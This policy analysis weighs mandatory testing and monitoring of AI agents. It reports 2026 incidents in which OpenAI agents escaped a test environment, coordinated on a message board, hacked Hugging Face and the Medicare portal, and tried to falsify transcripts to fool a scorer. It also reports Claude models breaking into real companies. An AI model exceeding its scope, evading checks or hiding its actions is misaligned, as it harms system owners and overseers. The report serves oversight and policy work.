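# Mandatory testing and monitoring of large AI models for unauthorized access to computer systems

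## What unauthorized access by AI means and what a duty would consist of

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. Most of these break-ins happened while the companies were training or testing their models. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing from the British House of Commons Library, describes the best-known case, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment and hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face.

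The incidents raised the question of who must make sure that an AI agent does not break into someone else's computer, which existing law only partly settles. Developers have largely decided for themselves how much to do and whom to tell. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome laws requiring them to report such breaches, and acknowledged that they had so far been free to decide whether to notify the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the "representatives of society need to make more decisions". As well as mandatory reporting, lawmakers are considering whether to require developers to test models for this behaviour in advance and monitor them for it while they run.

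Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent to find what a government spent on medicines last year in each region. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The agent downloads the public tables from the health ministry's statistics website, but one region is missing, and the site refuses a request for it. The agent tries altered requests until the server returns an internal folder, then opens the files there and gives the analyst a complete table. The table is correct, but it doesn't show her how the agent got the missing region's figures.

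The agent's scope is the systems it may use and the actions it may take for its task, here limited to the public pages of the site. Unauthorized access means entering or using a computer system, account or file without its owner's permission. The scope and the owner's permission usually coincide, but different people control them. The analyst, or the company that built the agent, sets the scope. Only the ministry can give permission to open its files, so no instruction from the analyst could have authorized the last step.

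The model inside such an agent may be a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Laws usually define frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them, and the duty applies above a stated threshold. Developers' own use of their models, before and after release, also matters here. To test how well a new model does research, staff can put a copy of the ministry's website in a test environment, a closed-off set of computers meant to have no effect outside. They can also let the agent use the real web, where any break-in during the test is a real one.

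A case close to the analyst's example occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching public medicine spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet described the model as "non-public" in its *Terms of Reference* for a review of the incident, so a duty that began at public release would not have covered it.

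### Misuse, theft and exceeding scope

Public debate conflates three dangers that call for different remedies. The first is misuse, in which a person who intends harm tells a model to hack something. Developers respond to this with filters and refusals. The second is theft, in which outsiders copy the trained model and run it without the developer's controls. The remedy is ordinary company security. The third, which is the subject here, is a model that exceeds its scope without being asked to, while still running where its developer or a legitimate user put it.

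Open Forum's *Running amok*, an Australian commentary on one of OpenAI's incidents, notes that much of the recent debate had been about malicious people using powerful models for cyberattacks, but in this case the AI acted on its own. It classes the incident as misalignment, the field's term for AI systems doing things their makers did not want, including following a badly worded instruction too literally.

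The distinction matters in practice because a safeguard against one danger can be useless against another. For example, a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking won't block a request about medicine spending, and securing the stored model doesn't restrain an agent that is running where it should be.

Cybersecurity tests are the closest to a borderline case because staff do tell the agent to hack, but only a practice target. In Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026), Kristen Moore, a scientist at Australia's national research agency CSIRO, said that in the Hugging Face case OpenAI was testing performance on cybersecurity challenges and nobody had told the models to attack an outside organization. An agent that leaves its practice target for a real company has exceeded its scope just as much as one that began with a question about medicines.

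### Why computer-crime law fits badly

Breaking into computers has long been a crime, but the existing offences are hard to apply to AI agents because they usually require intent or knowledge. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, Australian lawyer Blaine Hattie named unauthorized access to restricted data as the relevant Commonwealth example and called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent has no legal personality, so in law it can have neither intent nor knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove the intent or knowledge of the person or company that deployed it, even where the agent did things that its operator neither directed nor foresaw, and Hattie expected that to be very difficult.

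Lawyers generally read the main American and British statutes, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Computer Misuse Act 1990, as requiring that the accused meant to gain access. They read the British act as also requiring that the accused knew the access was unauthorized.

Where the offence requires intention, OpenAI's public account is a defence. In a statement carried by ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company said that during an internal evaluation "our models took actions we did not intend".

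Critics reply that developers have little reason to be surprised. Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Information Age that it was "a bit disingenuous" to call the behaviour misaligned, because the models "are programmed to overcome obstacles". This is a fair argument about blame, but it only partly settles criminal liability. An offence of intentional access concerns a particular entry, and a developer may expect that some agent will eventually get past some barrier without knowing that this agent was entering this portal. That general awareness is closer to recklessness or negligence. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, seems to have had this gap in mind when he said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", a remark reported in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare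 breach* (2026).

Did the Medicare access break Australian law as it stood? HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a partly machine-compiled news summary, states flatly that it did not. The evidence for so firm a statement is thin:

- In September 2026 the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the case did raise questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, as ITPro reported.
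- Government sources told the broadcaster ABC that a violation looked unlikely on a preliminary view, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian-language report.
- In November reporters asked the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. He did not answer directly, Information Age noted.
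- The federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, by HeadTopics' account.

The absence of charges therefore does not establish that the access was lawful. The case shows that the legal position can remain unclear months after a company discloses a break-in of this sort and apologizes for it.

Civil claims offer another route, though a narrow one. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access navigating privacy and cybersecurity risks*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, raises the possibility of suing a provider for a serious invasion of privacy after a data breach. Such a claim would help a person whose records an agent has exposed, but would be of little use to the owner of a portal that holds aggregate statistics.

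A duty to test and monitor would remove the need to prove what anyone intended at the time of the break-in. The regulator would only have to show that the company had skipped a test, kept no records or ignored an alarm. A "failure to prevent" offence, which Australia is considering, would be based on the same idea.

### Testing and monitoring

A capability test measures what a model can do when asked. Testers put a vulnerable server in a test environment, tell the model to break in, and count how often it succeeds. A behaviour test measures whether the model gets around a barrier without being told to. Testers give it an innocent task, such as compiling the medicine tables, with a barrier in the way and a route around it, and count how often the model takes that route.

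Tests of whether a model can break into computer systems and tests of whether it tries to without being told can give different results. One model might break into nine out of ten servers when instructed but never do so uninstructed, while a weaker model might try constantly and fail. A regulator who sees only capability scores learns how likely an attempt is to succeed, but very little about how often to expect one.

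The Medicare access happened during an internal capability evaluation, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The site at first denied the agent some of the information, and the agent got around the restriction. If testers in such an evaluation grade only the final answer, an agent that breaks in and returns the right figure gets full marks. Testers also have to examine the agent's steps, so that the run can provide evidence of its behaviour as well as its capability.

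Testing covers situations that somebody thought of in advance. Monitoring means recording and checking what agents do, either while they work or afterwards. Live checks can stop a break-in in progress, whereas a later review can only discover it, and only if the company kept the records. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025 and would add monitoring during the training of new models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

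The quality of monitoring depends on its detection rate, which is the share of real violations it catches, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless runs it flags. Both matter because violations are presumably rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents complete a million runs and exceed their scope in 100 of them. A monitor with a detection rate of 90 per cent catches 90 of these violations. If its false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, it also flags 9,999 harmless runs, so staff must review about 112 alarms for each violation caught. A law that required a high detection rate but set no limit on false alarms could leave a company with more alerts than its staff can review.

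### The four parts of a duty

Any duty has to settle which models it covers, what their developers must do, who checks, and what follows a breach.

Which models a duty covers depends partly on their size and partly on the circumstances in which they run. A compute threshold selects models by the computing power used to train them, but the model in the analyst's example could not have entered any system without a browser or some other tool. Rough describes a wider disagreement of this kind, in which some researchers hold that safety depends on the setting in which a system operates as well as on the model's capabilities. Lawmakers also have to decide whether the duty covers internal use.

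A law can prescribe the steps developers must take, such as tests, records and reporting deadlines. Alternatively, it can require that their agents stay out of other people's systems and let developers choose the method. Prescribed steps are easier to verify but can go out of date quickly. A required result does not go out of date in the same way, but developers have to show that they have achieved it.

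The developer, a government body or an independent auditor can do the checking. An independent auditor is an outside organization that examines whether the developer did what the law or its own policy requires. Australia's plan gives independent safety assessments to a government institute. In response, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the assessors, "How will we know they have the capability to do the job?", as quoted by Information Age.

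A company's breach of its duty is separate from a break-in by an AI agent, which can happen even if the company runs every test. The Australian proposals, as Information Age describes them, would penalize companies for breaching their safety and security obligations, refusing independent checks of their models, or failing to notify the government rapidly of an incident. Under that approach, a company that ran no tests would be liable even if its agents never broke into a system.

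### Two readings of "rule out"

If a law tells developers to rule out unauthorized access by their models, a strict reading would require proof that such access never happens, while a looser one would require evidence that it happens less often than a stated rate.

Testing cannot supply the strict kind of proof, because an agent can complete any number of runs without a violation and still commit one on the next. Only a barrier that the agent cannot cross could supply it. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that a developer could prevent such hacks simply by taking the agent's computer off the internet. That is good advice for many tests, but an agent that has to look up statistics online needs the connection, and the Hugging Face case shows that agents can get out of an environment their developer meant to be closed.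 The strict reading comes close to a ban on agents that work on the open web.

The statistical reading assumes that an agent exceeds its scope with probability *p* on each run, independently of other runs. The chance of seeing no violation in *n* test runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. So 30,000 clean runs support the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that violations occur less than once in 10,000 runs. A rate just below that limit would still produce almost 100 violations in a million runs of real use. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones. This is probably its weakest assumption, because agents meet barriers and loopholes on the web that no tester has thought to copy.

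After the Medicare access, Albanese said that "it can't be allowed to happen again", which expresses the strict reading. A law written that way could treat every break-in as a violation, and a regulator would need to prove only that it happened. Under the statistical reading, a single break-in proves little. Lawmakers would have to state publicly what rate of break-ins they would accept, and specify whether to count by run, task or hour, which tasks the tests must include, and how much confidence they require.

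## Breaches during cybersecurity tests in 2026

To measure how well a new model can hack, developers need to have it attempt attacks. They usually switch off the released product's safeguards for these tests, because refusals would show little about the model's skill. The main protection for everyone else is then the isolation of the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that this isolation had failed. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that staff had meant to close, while Anthropic's agents worked in one that mistakenly had internet access.

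### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercially available model that ran with reduced safeguards in the test. The other, which did most of the damage, was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

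Two outside groups, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, placed three researchers on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. The researchers examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appears on both METR's and Redwood's sites, but the two copies are a single source.

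OpenAI began launching the tests on 7 July and meant each agent to work alone. According to METR, there were at least tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July some of them got onto the public internet. Some also began leaving each other notes in an internal service that they all used to fetch software. Within three hours of the first note on the main version of this message board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 6 per cent of them used the board.

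On 11 July agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, the machines that run its live service, and about 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI reports that the agents went from one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. During the attack, they also used an account on another company's storage service and broke into a program that a customer of the cloud provider Modal was running.

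OpenAI did not knowingly end the attack. Many of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face was also the first to notice the breach. It announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On 19 July one of OpenAI's alarms went off because agents were tampering with OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible only because Hugging Face had already investigated the breach and cancelled the credentials. This was on 20 July, nine days after the agents had entered the production systems. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reconstructed the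 sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, using a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

### What OpenAI's staff had seen earlier

The behaviour emerged more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). OpenAI's technical report gives the main steps:

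- On 12 May an agent in a training run lacked a file that it needed and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began writing their own.
- Around 26 May agents reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to the message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
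- On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic brought down the shared software service. The next day responders discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it, and they took it offline and rebuilt it.
- On 7 July OpenAI resumed the tests, and within a day agents were back on the internet.

The evidence supports the common claim that OpenAI noticed the odd communication in May and continued training, but partly by inference. OpenAI acknowledges that it trained the research model while the message board and the unintended internet access existed, and it records no halt before late July. It does not explicitly state that training continued after the team's observation, or say whether that team had the authority to stop it. METR cannot settle the point because OpenAI limited the outside investigation to 26 June through 13 July, so everything known about May comes from OpenAI.

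Agents can learn this behaviour during training, before a duty that applied only to finished models would begin. In one training task, OpenAI told an agent to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of its machine, changed the time and received a reward, which made similar conduct more likely. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as the run went on. Unauthorized messages between agents had not become much more frequent overall, but serious ones, such as those sharing data the agents were not meant to share, had increased sharply.

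A duty that applied only to released products would miss even more. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the software and instructions around its commercial coding agent could cut a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1 per cent of its level in the tests. The versions of a model that customers use may therefore be the least likely to cause such damage.

The June and July alarms show a different weakness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", and failing to act seems to have been the bigger problem. On 27 June the tool worked, and responders correctly identified the test and the message board. But OpenAI admits that on 5 and 6 July the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the board or grasp its significance. If a law had required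 only that OpenAI monitor its agents and investigate alarms, it could have argued on 27 June that it was complying.

OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity that sets off a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes of receiving the alert that it is a false alarm. The false-alarm rate therefore matters more, because each false alarm they can't resolve in time stops work. Staff who lose a day's work to false alarms every week will be tempted to dismiss alerts quickly.

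OpenAI adds that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the assessment itself, after it knew what to look for, and METR's terms excluded the planned remedies. The warning would also have helped only if someone had used it to stop the run.

### Why the agents attacked, and what they knew

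Many of the hacking tasks seem to have had no legitimate solution, which may explain why agents attacked an unrelated company. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some agents could keep working for days, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to use the board. ExploitGym had accidentally become a test of the agents' behaviour, with an unintended way around the barrier.

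OpenAI and METR give different explanations for why hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasizes that the agents were looking for ready-made solutions, which they thought Hugging Face might host. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly, and they were looking for a way around that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had installed no such check, and the agents could have passed by simply submitting the flags.

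The evidence for METR's reading is only suggestive. The investigators used an AI model to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for around 60 per cent and solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent, but METR did not check the labels carefully and often found the two motives hard to separate. In either case the agents were trying to get a passing grade, so hiding the answers better would not have removed the incentive.

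Whether the agents knew they were exceeding their scope matters more for a legal duty. The instructions limited them to the specified flaw, and METR found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were doing something unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR saw no agent in the transcripts it sampled conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent declined to take part, and a few others held back from particular steps, but ethical reservations rarely changed what the agents did.

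No agent told a human either. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered it, and some of those wrote that they saw no way to do so. Giving agents an obvious channel for such reports would take little effort, although METR saw no agent look for one.

### Monitoring groups of agents

A monitor that read each agent's reasoning separately would probably have caught much of this, but it could have missed how the agents influenced each other. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that others could learn from the result. One coordinating agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

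Monitoring has to cover the services that agents share and the traffic between runs that are supposed to be separate, because a single note in a shared folder looks harmless, and so does a single agent reading it. OpenAI thinks the habit of leaving notes grew out of training in which agents benefited from collaborating through an approved tool. If that is right, other developers who train agents to work in teams should expect similar behavior. METR notes that there are already reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

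Monitoring also needs records that the agents can't falsify. Because these agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, they worked on ways to make a transcript show an action they hadn't taken in place of the one they had. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the set. All the cases it found were small trials, and it found only rare, weak signs of agents trying to deceive people rather than automatic checks.

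OpenAI, however, states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. OpenAI may mean that its logs accurately recorded whatever the agent's machine sent back, even when it was false. A regulator would need to know whether that is what OpenAI means, because an accurate log of false output is poor evidence of what an agent did. One remedy is to keep a second record, such as network logs, on machines that the agents cannot reach, and compare the two.

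Because the transcripts were so long, METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of them. The investigators noticed no lies, but said they could not be confident of detecting any. The figures for agents and messages are fairly reliable because they come from counting entries and tracing them to their authors, but conclusions about motives and deception deserve more caution.

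### Claude in three companies' systems

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic began searching its test records for similar incidents and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By 24 July, it had found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations, as it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

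The earliest incidents dated from April and went unnoticed at Anthropic for at least 12 weeks. Anthropic informed the organizations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything either, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its findings on 30 July. Relying on victims to report breaches would therefore have failed in this case, although it would have worked for Hugging Face.

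The tests were again exercises in finding a flag, this time inside the network of a made-up company. Irregular, a contractor that builds test environments and helps run them, supplied the environment. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7. Its target was a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, the agent failed to reach the fictional target, found the real company and broke in. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. The model's reasoning shows that it eventually recognized the system as real in all four runs, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them. In two runs, it decided that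 the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it remained available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans such packages for malware, and the model collected that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Anthropic's total of three organizations includes the security company but not the owners of the other 14 systems, so the number of affected parties depends on whether those owners are counted.

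The third model, an unreleased research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped later in the run after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic finds it somewhat encouraging that its newest model behaved best, but warns against reading much into three isolated cases.

Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that tested 10,000 independent runs would have a 65 per cent chance of seeing no break-ins. Anthropic's runs were not independent, since four of the six used the same scenario, with the same unlucky company name and the same open connection. The rate per run therefore mostly reflects how often Anthropic used a faulty environment, and should not be treated as a stable property of the model. Regulators who want to set a permitted rate would have to count faulty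 environments as well as runs.

Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, the harness being the software around the model. This reasonably describes how each run began, since Claude had been told something false about where it was. It is less convincing for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognized a real company's system and continued anyway. Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, including trying to get money for a phone number so that it could register an account.

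### Putting the scope in writing

None of the companies had given permission, so the access was unauthorized however Claude interpreted its task. But Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, so it is unclear whether Claude exceeded its scope. Without stated limits, a tester cannot count violations, and a developer can always say afterwards that the model interpreted its instructions as including the target.

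OpenAI's agents acknowledged breaking ExploitGym's rules, which were much clearer than those in Anthropic's tests. The ExploitGym transcripts are therefore evidence of how OpenAI's models behave when they know the limits. Anthropic's transcripts are mainly evidence of how models behave when they are given no limits and a wrong description of their environment, at least until a model realized that its target was real.

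Anthropic thinks that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had explained which systems were in and out of scope. OpenAI's experience suggests that clear instructions are not always enough, since its agents had them and found reasons to ignore them. Writing the scope down is still worthwhile because it lets outsiders identify violations. A usable version would list the permitted systems and actions and tell the agent to stop and report if it encounters anything else.

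The agent's instructions would also have to be accurate about internet access. Claude was wrongly told that it had no internet connection, which gave it a reason to treat every real system it met as part of the simulation. Realistic tests need fictional companies and invented documents, but not false statements about whether the agent can reach the outside world. A law could require staff to confirm any statement about such access before a run.

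### Checking isolation before a run

In the simplest isolation check, staff try to reach the internet from every machine the agent will be able to use. If any attempt succeeds, the test does not start. Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet access paths is one of the steps that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. Such a check would take little effort and would very likely detect an open connection like the one in Irregular's environment.

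A simple check of whether agents could reach outside addresses would not have been enough at OpenAI, where agents had no direct internet connection and got out through previously unknown flaws. After the rebuild on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the shared service failed, as they should have, so anyone running the check that day could honestly have recorded a pass. Less than two days after the rebuild, agents had found another way out.

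A law should therefore require a passed check before a test starts, but not treat it as proof that the environment will contain the models. OpenAI now plans two independent layers of network isolation for its riskier work, so that one unknown flaw is not enough for a breach. It is also developing tools that use its own models to attack its environments regularly. These attacks seem especially important, because a check designed around what a human tester would try may miss flaws that hundreds of cooperating agents will find.

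Environments also change between runs. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. A check made before the first run would not have covered this material. Developers would need to remove such material and repeat the check whenever they reuse an environment.

### Developer and contractor

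Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which it presents as good practice for learning from mistakes. This does not settle who would be liable under a law. Irregular supplied the environment, while Anthropic chose the model, removed the usual safeguards and wrote the instructions. Both companies had the chance to catch the error, and Anthropic says either could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

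One option is to divide the duty by what each company controls, making the contractor responsible for the network and the developer responsible for the model. This fits the Irregular case badly, although it seems fair, because the error arose from a misunderstanding between the two companies. Each could have done its own part while assuming that the other had dealt with the connection.

It would be safer to require the developer to have evidence before each run that the isolation works, no matter who built the environment, because only the developer can call off the run in every case. The contractor would have to disclose its network configuration, keep logs, and report any sign that an agent has escaped.

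Anthropic uses outside partners partly because they assess its models independently. A developer that inspects a contractor's environment in detail may weaken that independence by learning what the test contains or gaining influence over it. Limiting the inspection to the network boundary would avoid most of this problem, because the developer can check whether an agent can get out without seeing the tasks.

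## Late detection of access to Australian government websites

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal while researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI had told the agents that attacked Hugging Face to hack something, but it had given this agent an ordinary research question. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) largely reproduces a statement in which OpenAI explained that it gives its models many such questions so that they learn to find and interpret published figures. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover the break-in and another four to tell the Australian government.

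### From the break-in to the prime minister's office

In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts in order. According to these messages, the break-in happened at around 4 or 5 am on Friday 19 June, Australian eastern time. It was still 18 June in California, which may be why many reports give the earlier date.

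The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another federal agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found that the Medicare server would carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page without requiring an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

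OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during the review of old runs that followed the Hugging Face attack. The company then waited 29 days. Jason Kwon of OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had wanted to understand more of the facts first. In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and did not mention the breach. According to The Straits Times, Kwon said that Altman did not yet know about it, although others in the company did.

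At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They began investigating the claim after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. They notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, the same day, according to TechRadar. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email, and Albanese announced it in New York on 23 September.

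The prime minister's office learned of the break-in 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it, and the report then took nine days to move through the government. Better monitoring would have shortened only the first period. A reporting deadline would have shortened the second, but an email to the same inbox could still have taken nine days to reach anyone senior.

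The email also differed from OpenAI's later account of whether the model had accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys. It said OpenAI had found no evidence of this, but eighteen days later OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Either the company had learned more by then or the email was wrong. The difference mattered to Services Australia because an owner who believes that no credentials have leaked has little reason to replace them. Kwon told the inquiry that it is better to inform people early "even with partial information", which seems right, but a rule requiring early notice would also have to require prompt corrections.

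Services Australia did not detect the break-in on its own. Kwon agreed with a suggestion at the inquiry that it "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, Information Age reported. Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its systems had not detected the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The portal was an old system, and Kwon described the break-in as "not super-sophisticated". Many public bodies run old systems, so a duty that relied on victims to detect and report break-ins would work worst for them.

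### How many government sites

Reports differ on how many Australian government sites were involved. The Straits Times counts the Medicare portal and three others, while Information Age refers to "at least five" without naming a fifth. OpenAI's statement names four agencies, and four is the best-supported figure. The higher number may come from counting web addresses, since one agency can run several. The table summarizes OpenAI's account of what its agents did at each agency.

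| Agency | What the agents did | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands on the Medicare statistics server and wrote files to it | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics |
| Victorian Department of Health | Found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system | Reporting configuration and aggregate survey statistics |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Requested technical data through a public crime map, which supplies credentials for browser requests | Application configuration, operational jobs and logs, and website metadata |
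| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Tried to bypass access controls and failed, then used outside browsing and download services | Aggregate statistics that appear to have been public |

Of the four sites, only Medicare was clearly broken into. On the day the government disclosed that case, Marles said that the agents' contact with the other three sites appeared to be "entirely normal", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI published its account four days later, which made that description hard to defend. An agent that finds and uses an exposed key has probably gone further than the key's owner intended, although OpenAI says that this depends on the Victorian agency's access policies. The crime map case is less clearly a break-in because the site itself supplied the credentials. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried to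 break in but failed.

A monitor can record that a server answered a request, but someone has to ask the server's owner whether they would have agreed to it. If a law required developers to report only confirmed unauthorized access, they could leave the Victorian case unreported until they were certain the access was unauthorized. Requiring them to report suspected access as well would avoid this delay.

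### Attempts that outsiders found

OpenAI's agents had tried to break into American sites a few weeks earlier. On 25 and 26 May they repeatedly tried to retrieve an archival photograph of a historic tuberculosis treatment centre from the University of New Mexico's digital library. The university has found no evidence that they compromised its systems or data, according to KANW's *New Mexico AG Torrez urges Congress for AI regulation after attempted OpenAI* (2026). On 28 May agents probed Data USA, which publishes American government data, also apparently without success.

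In KANW's *New Mexico attorney general and state lawmaker announce push to rein in*, a report on a proposed state law, officials said the university and the state's justice department learned of the May attempts four months later from a New York Times article. But OpenAI told the Times that it had contacted the university. Both statements could be true if the message arrived very late or went to the wrong person, as nearly happened in Australia. Attorney General Raúl Torrez has asked the university to confirm whether OpenAI contacted it directly.

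The article drew on work by Transluce, a research lab that studies AI oversight. Its researchers had no access to OpenAI's records, so they used public traces from urlquery.net, a free service that scans web addresses. The agents had apparently sent tens of thousands of queries through the service to avoid access restrictions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) describes the pattern Transluce found. The agents first tried to retrieve data in the normal way, met errors, and then probed the site for flaws they could exploit. A firewall blocked them at the Institute of Health and Welfare, so they fetched the same public file from a server the institute used for pages not yet in production.

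Transluce considers the activity minor and saw no evidence of successful exploitation in these three cases, but its record is incomplete. On 14 June agents created a disposable email address and tried to use it to register with urlquery.net. An account would have let them make their scans private. The earliest clear case of agents using the service dates from 6 March, and weaker evidence goes back to November 2025.

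OpenAI confirmed these incidents, and its spokeswoman said its review would take months, according to a New York Times report reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI’s AI Tried Breaching 4 Other Targets, Without Prompting*. The company is examining the most serious incidents first, which is reasonable for warning victims, but failed attempts also matter to a regulator. The agents in New Mexico behaved much like the one that entered the Medicare portal, and may have failed mainly because the website was better defended. A count of successful break-ins would exclude the New Mexico attempts.

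### OpenAI's search of old records

OpenAI's review covers around 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. It uses about 7,000 dedicated GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and costs the company more than US$500,000 a day. Information Age reported that OpenAI gave these figures shortly before the inquiry's hearing on 6 October. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

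The daily cost works out to about $3 per GPU per hour, so it may include little besides computing. A month of searching costs at least $15 million. The documents tabled in parliament describe a review of "billions" of training and test runs. If these runs account for all 50 petabytes, the average record is at most 25 megabytes, which is still thousands of pages of text. People could read only a tiny fraction of this data, so OpenAI uses its own models to help search it.

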